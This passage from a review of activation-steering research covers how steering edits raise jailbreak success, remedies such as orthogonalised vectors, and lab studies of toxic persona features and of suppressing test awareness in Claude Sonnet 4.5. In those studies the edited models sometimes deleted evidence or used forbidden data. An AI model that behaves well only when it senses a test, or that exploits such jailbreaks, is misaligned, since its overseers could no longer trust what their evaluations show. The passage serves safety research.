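Both edits also made the models less safe. On 400 plain harmful requests, the compliance edit raised attack success in Llama 3 from 2% to 38.5%, a large loss of safety for an edit that only eliminated the last 2% of needless refusals. The JSON edit raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2. An automated attack called CoP already succeeded 77% of the time against unedited Llama 2, and this rose to 95% with the compliance edit and 89% with the JSON edit. Two other automated attacks also became more successful, but Xiong and colleagues tried these on only 50 requests, so the JSON edit's increases of 4 and 6 points amount to two and three requests.

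The measured damage depends heavily on which judge scores the answers. Xiong and colleagues also measured how often the models refused a second set of plain harmful requests, using a small classifier and a fine-tuned language model as judges. The table gives the classifier's refusal rates first, then the language model's.

| Model | Unedited | Compliance edit | JSON edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85% / 90% | 79% / 83% | 75% / 86% |
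| Llama 3 | 25% / 86% | 11% / 30% | 23% / 83% |
| Gemma | 85% / 90% | 53% / 68% | 70% / 85% |

The two judges' estimates of how often unedited Llama 3 refuses differ by 61 points, but both judges found fewer refusals after every edit. According to the second judge, the JSON edit lowered the refusal rate by only 3 to 5 points.

The compliance results may also overstate the loss of safety a careful developer would see. Xiong and colleagues chose the compliance edit's strength partly for a low refusal rate on harmful questions, but a developer would normally want to keep that rate high. The JSON edit's strength comes from a formula, so its results are better evidence that a harmless goal can weaken safety.

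Xiong and colleagues trace the damage to the first few tokens of the answer. The probability of an answer factors into

p(answer) = p(first k tokens) × p(remaining tokens, given the first k).

Earlier research suggests that safety training mainly affects the first factor. A model usually refuses if it opens with "Sorry" and answers if it opens another way. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and 90% of its other openings lead to a harmful answer. Attack success is then 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8%. If an edit lowers the share of refusing openings to 60%, attack success rises to 36%, even if the edit doesn't change how the model continues from a given opening. A JSON edit can have this effect because it favours opening with a data structure over an apology.

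To test this account, they compared the edited and unedited models' next-token probabilities throughout 125 harmful answers. The two models differed most over the first few tokens, and more on harmful answers than on harmless ones. This fits the account but doesn't prove it, because later tokens are easier to predict from the text before them, so many edits would probably have their largest effect near the start.

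### Nine behaviours in six models

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested a wider range of edits and larger models. They computed difference-of-means vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and a preference for short-term rewards, and added them to Llama 2 and Gemma models with 7 billion parameters and to four Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. The tests used 100 harmful requests, both plain and with two simple types of jailbreak, prefix injection and refusal suppression.

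Edits raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the behaviour. On plain requests, the changes were usually under 15 points. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made jailbreaks more successful, while steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made them less so. Reversing an edit roughly reversed its effect on safety.

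The meaning of a behaviour was thus an unreliable guide to its effect on safety. A better predictor was the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. For each model, Li and colleagues fitted

change in attack success per unit of strength = a + b · cos(v, r),

where v is the steering vector and r the refusal direction. Under prefix injection, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, so vectors that pointed away from refusal made attacks more successful. The smallest Qwen model showed no such relationship under that attack, though it did in the other two conditions.

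This seems to contradict Ong and colleagues, who found that similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict changes in refusal. But Ong and colleagues tested about 50 behaviours per model and rated written answers to mostly ordinary prompts, while Li and colleagues tested nine behaviours and counted successful attacks. Each of Li and colleagues' correlations rests on only nine points, so a few extreme vectors can make it strong. A vector that points strongly away from refusal is a warning sign, but low similarity doesn't show that an edit is safe.

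Li and colleagues also report that larger models are more sensitive. Among the Qwen models under prefix injection, the fitted line was steepest for the model with 32 billion parameters. But the study used the same range of multipliers for every model without equalising the lengths of the vectors, so the larger models' representations may have been shifted further.

In most models, the edits changed general test scores much less than safety, although MMLU accuracy shifted by up to 12 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. On TriviaQA, no edit changed any Qwen model's score by as much as 0.1 points. This is surprising because the edits altered other answers, so they may not have been active during this test.

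### Why ordinary tests miss the damage

Suppose a model refuses when a score w·h is above zero, where h is the activation and w a direction that tracks harm. Adding αv to the activation changes the score to

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v).

The edit shifts every prompt's score by the same amount, α(w·v), and whether that changes the model's decision depends on where the prompt started. With a shift of −2, the scores might change as follows:

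| Prompt | Score before | Score after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −4 | −6 | Still answers |
| Plain harmful | 5 | 3 | Still refuses |
| Disguised harmful | 1 | −1 | Now answers |

A developer who tests only the first two kinds of prompt sees no change. The unedited model had a safety margin of 5 on plain harmful requests but only 1 on disguised ones, and the edit eliminated the margin on disguised ones.

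Goyal and Daumé III plotted layer-20 activations from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and found that harmful requests with jailbreak prefixes lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. An edit that makes the model more willing to answer requests near the harmless ones also affects the jailbreak requests there.

As with the TERM plots, prompts that lie close together here may still be separable in the full space, and the SafeInt classifiers did distinguish jailbreaks from harmless requests. Both findings can be true if disguised requests resemble harmless ones along the direction that triggers refusal but differ from them in other directions. A better edit could then, in principle, treat the two kinds of request differently.

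Xiong and colleagues used a two-dimensional map of Llama 3's activations at layer 30 to see how the edits move harmful prompts. The compliance edit moved 61% of them to the harmless side, and the JSON edit moved 58%. Yet according to the second judge in the table above, the compliance edit cut refusals by 56 points and the JSON edit by only 3. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the maps distort distances, and crossing the line in them evidently predicts the model's behavior poorly.

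### Remedies

A developer can include control examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals, among the examples that define the edit. The results from Goyal and Daumé III above already include them where the method allows. When they left these examples out, the difference-of-means edit reduced safety under jailbreak prefixes by the same 0.28 on Llama 3.1, and by about the same average amount across the four models. Control examples clearly reduced the average loss for only one method, a gradient-trained vector, and they also made that vector much worse at reducing over-refusal in some models.

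Xiong and colleagues got better results when they rebuilt the compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions with compliant answers and 50 harmful ones with refusals. In Llama 3, attack success on plain requests was 5% with this vector, compared with 36% for the original compliance edit and 4% for the unedited model. Under the CoP attack, the figures were 76%, 93% and 73%, respectively. But the unedited model refused only two of 100 harmless requests, and the new vector reduced this to one, so the test had too few refusals to establish whether the new vector can still reduce them substantially. The original vector also promoted compliance indiscriminately, so more of its damage may have been avoidable than with a more selective edit.

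**Orthogonal directions.** If an edit weakens safety by pointing away from refusal, removing that part of the vector should help. Partial orthogonalisation computes

w = f − λ(f·r)r,

where f is a direction for over-refusal, r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and λ sets how much of the overlap to remove. The method then removes w from the model's activations. In the trials by Goyal and Daumé III, it lost an average of 0.14 of safety under jailbreak prefixes, compared with 0.19 for the difference of means.

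Li and colleagues removed all overlap with the refusal direction from each of their steering vectors. This reduced the average change in attack success, whether up or down, by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest the effect was modest because refusal may depend on several directions and because later layers may turn the remaining vector back into something that affects refusal.

**A learned direction.** Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, search for the direction to remove instead of assuming that it is the refusal direction. Their method, from August 2026, replaces the steering vector v with

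v* = v − (v·r)r,

where r is now a direction of length 1 found by gradient descent. The search tries to keep the probability of refusal words such as "cannot" at least as high on harmful prompts as in the unedited model. It has to satisfy two limits: the model's outputs must stay close to those of the original edit on prompts about the target behaviour, and refusals of harmless prompts must not increase. Each limit has a weight that updates after every step,

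weight ← max(0, weight + η · (loss − limit)),

where η is a step size. The weight grows while the search violates the limit and shrinks once it complies, so nobody has to balance the three goals by hand.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on plain harmful requests and six types of attack. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the worst case in brackets.

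| Edit | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Average attack success fell below the unedited level in both Qwen models and came within a point of it in Llama. On average, the repaired vectors had 105%, 88% and 113% of the original effect on behaviour in the three models, in the order of the table. Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful rose to at most about 3 points above the unedited level. Both limits were necessary, because dropping them in a test on Llama lowered attack success by a further 2 points but raised refusals of harmless requests by 50 points.

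Goyal and Daumé III had warned that tuning an edit on known jailbreaks might not protect against new ones. Li and Kasneci used three types of attack in their search, and their vectors also protected against three automated types that the search hadn't used. Unlike Shah and colleagues in their trial of activation consistency training, however, they didn't train a separate attacker against each repaired model.

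Li and Kasneci conclude that the original vectors contain a separable component that damages safety. Their results are stronger evidence that the remedy works than that this component exists. Removing one freely chosen direction from v can produce a vector pointing anywhere within 90 degrees of it, so the search had nearly as much freedom as training a new vector. The trial shows that some vectors affect behaviour similarly with much less damage to safety, whether or not the original vector contained such a component.

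Even with any of these remedies, a developer can miss an attack that the tests didn't include. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers treat a steering vector as a change to the product by attacking the edited model before release, comparing it with the unedited one, and repeating the tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

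## What laboratories report from their own models

Most of the trials so far used open models, but developers can also edit the activations of their own commercial models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published such experiments. They mostly use edits to test or explain a model, rather than to change the answers customers receive.

### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early study with measured results. A few months earlier, the company had shown that turning up one sparse autoencoder feature made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. To test whether such edits work reliably, its researchers picked 29 features related to social bias and political views and added each one to the residual stream at nine strengths between −20 and 20.

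Scores on MMLU and on a test of medical questions changed fairly little when the steering strength was between −5 and 5. Outside that range, scores fell sharply and the model sometimes became unusable. The range was the same for all 29 features, which suggests that the damage depended more on the steering strength than on the concept being steered.

Even within this range, some features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Moving a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. A feature's label describes the text that activates it, which need not match the effect of adding it.

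The best result came from a feature for presenting multiple perspectives. Raising it from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without reducing accuracy on the bias test, although the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. In a preliminary comparison on political questions, prompting was about as effective and as specific as steering. Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and that edited models would need careful evaluation before deployment. All the tests were multiple-choice, so they did not show how the edits would affect longer answers.

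*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with Phi-3 Mini, a small open model. Steering towards refusal made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on benchmarks of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals can't explain the lower scores.

Some steering papers with Anthropic's name on them report experiments on open models rather than Claude, including the work on persona vectors, the assistant axis and Shone and Dunlap's single-neuron steering.

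### Misaligned personas in GPT-4o

OpenAI's main published experiment concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. For example, after OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features behind this change. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, then narrowed the list in three steps:

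1. They compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using 44 test prompts, and kept 1,000 candidates on the basis of how much their activation had increased.
2. They added each candidate to the original GPT-4o and measured how often it gave malicious or unethical answers.
3. For the most effective features, they adjusted the strength to get the largest effect while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. Ten features remained.

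The strongest of the ten features, called the "toxic persona" feature, is active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misaligned answers in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for satire did cause factual errors.

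Fine-tuning alone had raised the activation of the toxic persona feature, and the size of the increase separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. This makes it more likely that the models use the feature when they aren't being steered. But the researchers set the steering strength by how coherent the text remained, not by the values the feature reaches in misaligned models, so the experiment doesn't show what steering the feature to those values would do.

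*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that tests of this kind also need matched random controls. Wang and colleagues compared 1,000 features with one another, but all of them came from a list already selected partly through fine-tuning.

An outside group has since found the same pattern in four open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of such answers. This supports the general finding, though it can't confirm the particular features reported in GPT-4o.

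Wang and colleagues proposed repairing a misaligned model with more fine-tuning rather than a permanent run-time edit. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. They also proposed using the features as an early warning. When 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. This was an easy case, because the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for and had prompts that revealed it.

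### Reducing the sense of being tested

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a 2025 document describing the model and its safety tests, reports using steering to help determine whether the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, which ordinary tests can't show. One set of tests put the model in 100 invented situations where it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence, apparently without being caught. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

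The researchers assembled 14 vectors that might represent this recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these features had become more active on misalignment tests during training. The remaining four of the 14 vectors came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing an AI undergoing a test and one describing an AI in conversation with a user. For each vector, the researchers repeated the tests while subtracting it at every token.

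Every vector made the model mention being tested less often. Some also led to unethical actions:

| Test | Misaligned actions, unedited | Misaligned actions, edited | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented situations (100 prompts) | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | Not given |

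One or two misaligned actions in 100 could easily be chance, but eight or nine are less likely to be, even when they come from the most effective of 14 vectors. The researchers also subtracted ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions, so a large disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. The control is less informative about the four vectors from prompt pairs, because their lengths varied.

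An earlier snapshot of the same model reacted more strongly. Almost every vector eliminated its mentions of testing, and in some cases it took misaligned actions more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic infers that the model improved during training partly because it got better at recognising tests, and partly because its behaviour improved in ways that don't depend on recognising them.

The edits also changed the model's behavior in longer audits, in which another AI system played the user and set up the scenario. The researchers used weaker edits in these audits to keep the text coherent. In one audit, the unedited model refused to train a system on user data marked "Do Not Use". With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. The edits mainly made the model go along with harmful instructions rather than pursue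 harmful goals of its own.

Another possible explanation is that the edit impaired the model's reasoning. In one of the invented situations, the edited model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic also can't rule out that some vectors mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour. The "fake or suspicious content" feature is a plausible example, since noticing something suspicious could help a model recognise wrongdoing as well as a test.

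To test whether the features matter without an edit, the researchers had the earlier snapshot answer each of the 100 prompts ten times. Among answers that didn't mention testing, the features' activations predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. The features therefore seem to explain a small part of the model's ordinary behaviour. The researchers also tuned the strengths of the edits to produce the largest visible effect without badly degrading the text, so the 8–9% figure doesn't estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use.

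The technique is easier to judge when the right answer is known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kinds of data in a program) more often when it appeared to be under evaluation. They then steered it with a vector computed from the model before this training. The steered model wrote code during evaluation as it would in deployment. This is good evidence that the technique can work, though a coding habit may be easier to uncover than a tendency to deceive. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered perceived test awareness up and down and found that the effect on compliance varied between models.

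### From edits to readings in 2026

Anthropic used a new method of reading activations in its release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method. It trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description, rewarding descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

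In one case from the audit, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In a conversation that ended in Russian, the readings suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

Steering offers a way to check such readings. If R(text) is the activation reconstructed from a description, the researchers edit the description and compute

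Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description),

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

With α = 0.5, the steering vector is half as long as the activation. The researchers tested this on a couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish with "rabbit". They replaced the description's references to rabbits with references to mice, and steered at the end of the first line. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. That is good evidence that the description reflected something the model used, but this success rate would be poor for an edit in a product. The descriptions usually get the general theme right, but they can contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions.

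Later system cards continue to measure unspoken test awareness. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic looked for it in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, and studied the effect of suppressing it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated review linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A high rate of awareness would matter less if the model behaved the same way without it. Experiments like those on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could help estimate the difference.

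### Monitors and edits in products

In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. These tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason to want them now, according to Lindsey, is that newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down, so people can learn less from their written reasoning.

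These monitors read activations without changing them. There is much less public evidence of edits in products. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public use a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, but this was a research demonstration. None of the laboratory reports above describes a lasting run-time edit in a commercial service.

One likely reason, though this is an inference, is that mistakes in reading representations are easier to contain than mistakes in editing them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitors that trigger automated safeguards or human review. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of a million answers, reviewers can check those 10,000 and leave the rest alone. An edit that is always on affects all million answers, and reviewers have no flag to show which ones it made worse. The difference is smaller for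 gated edits, which apply only to some answers, and a monitor that blocks answers automatically can also do immediate harm. Monitors can also miss dangerous answers, and the institute warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

Outsiders can do little to check the laboratories' results. They can't repeat the Claude or GPT-4o experiments without access to the models' activations, and the account of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests explains how the researchers scaled the vectors but doesn't give the actual strengths. Follow-up work by Vetter and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues tests similar ideas on other models. Laboratories also choose which experiments to publish, and may not disclose an edit for commercial or security reasons. If a developer trained an edit into the weights before release, users would have no obvious way to tell it from ordinary fine-tuning.
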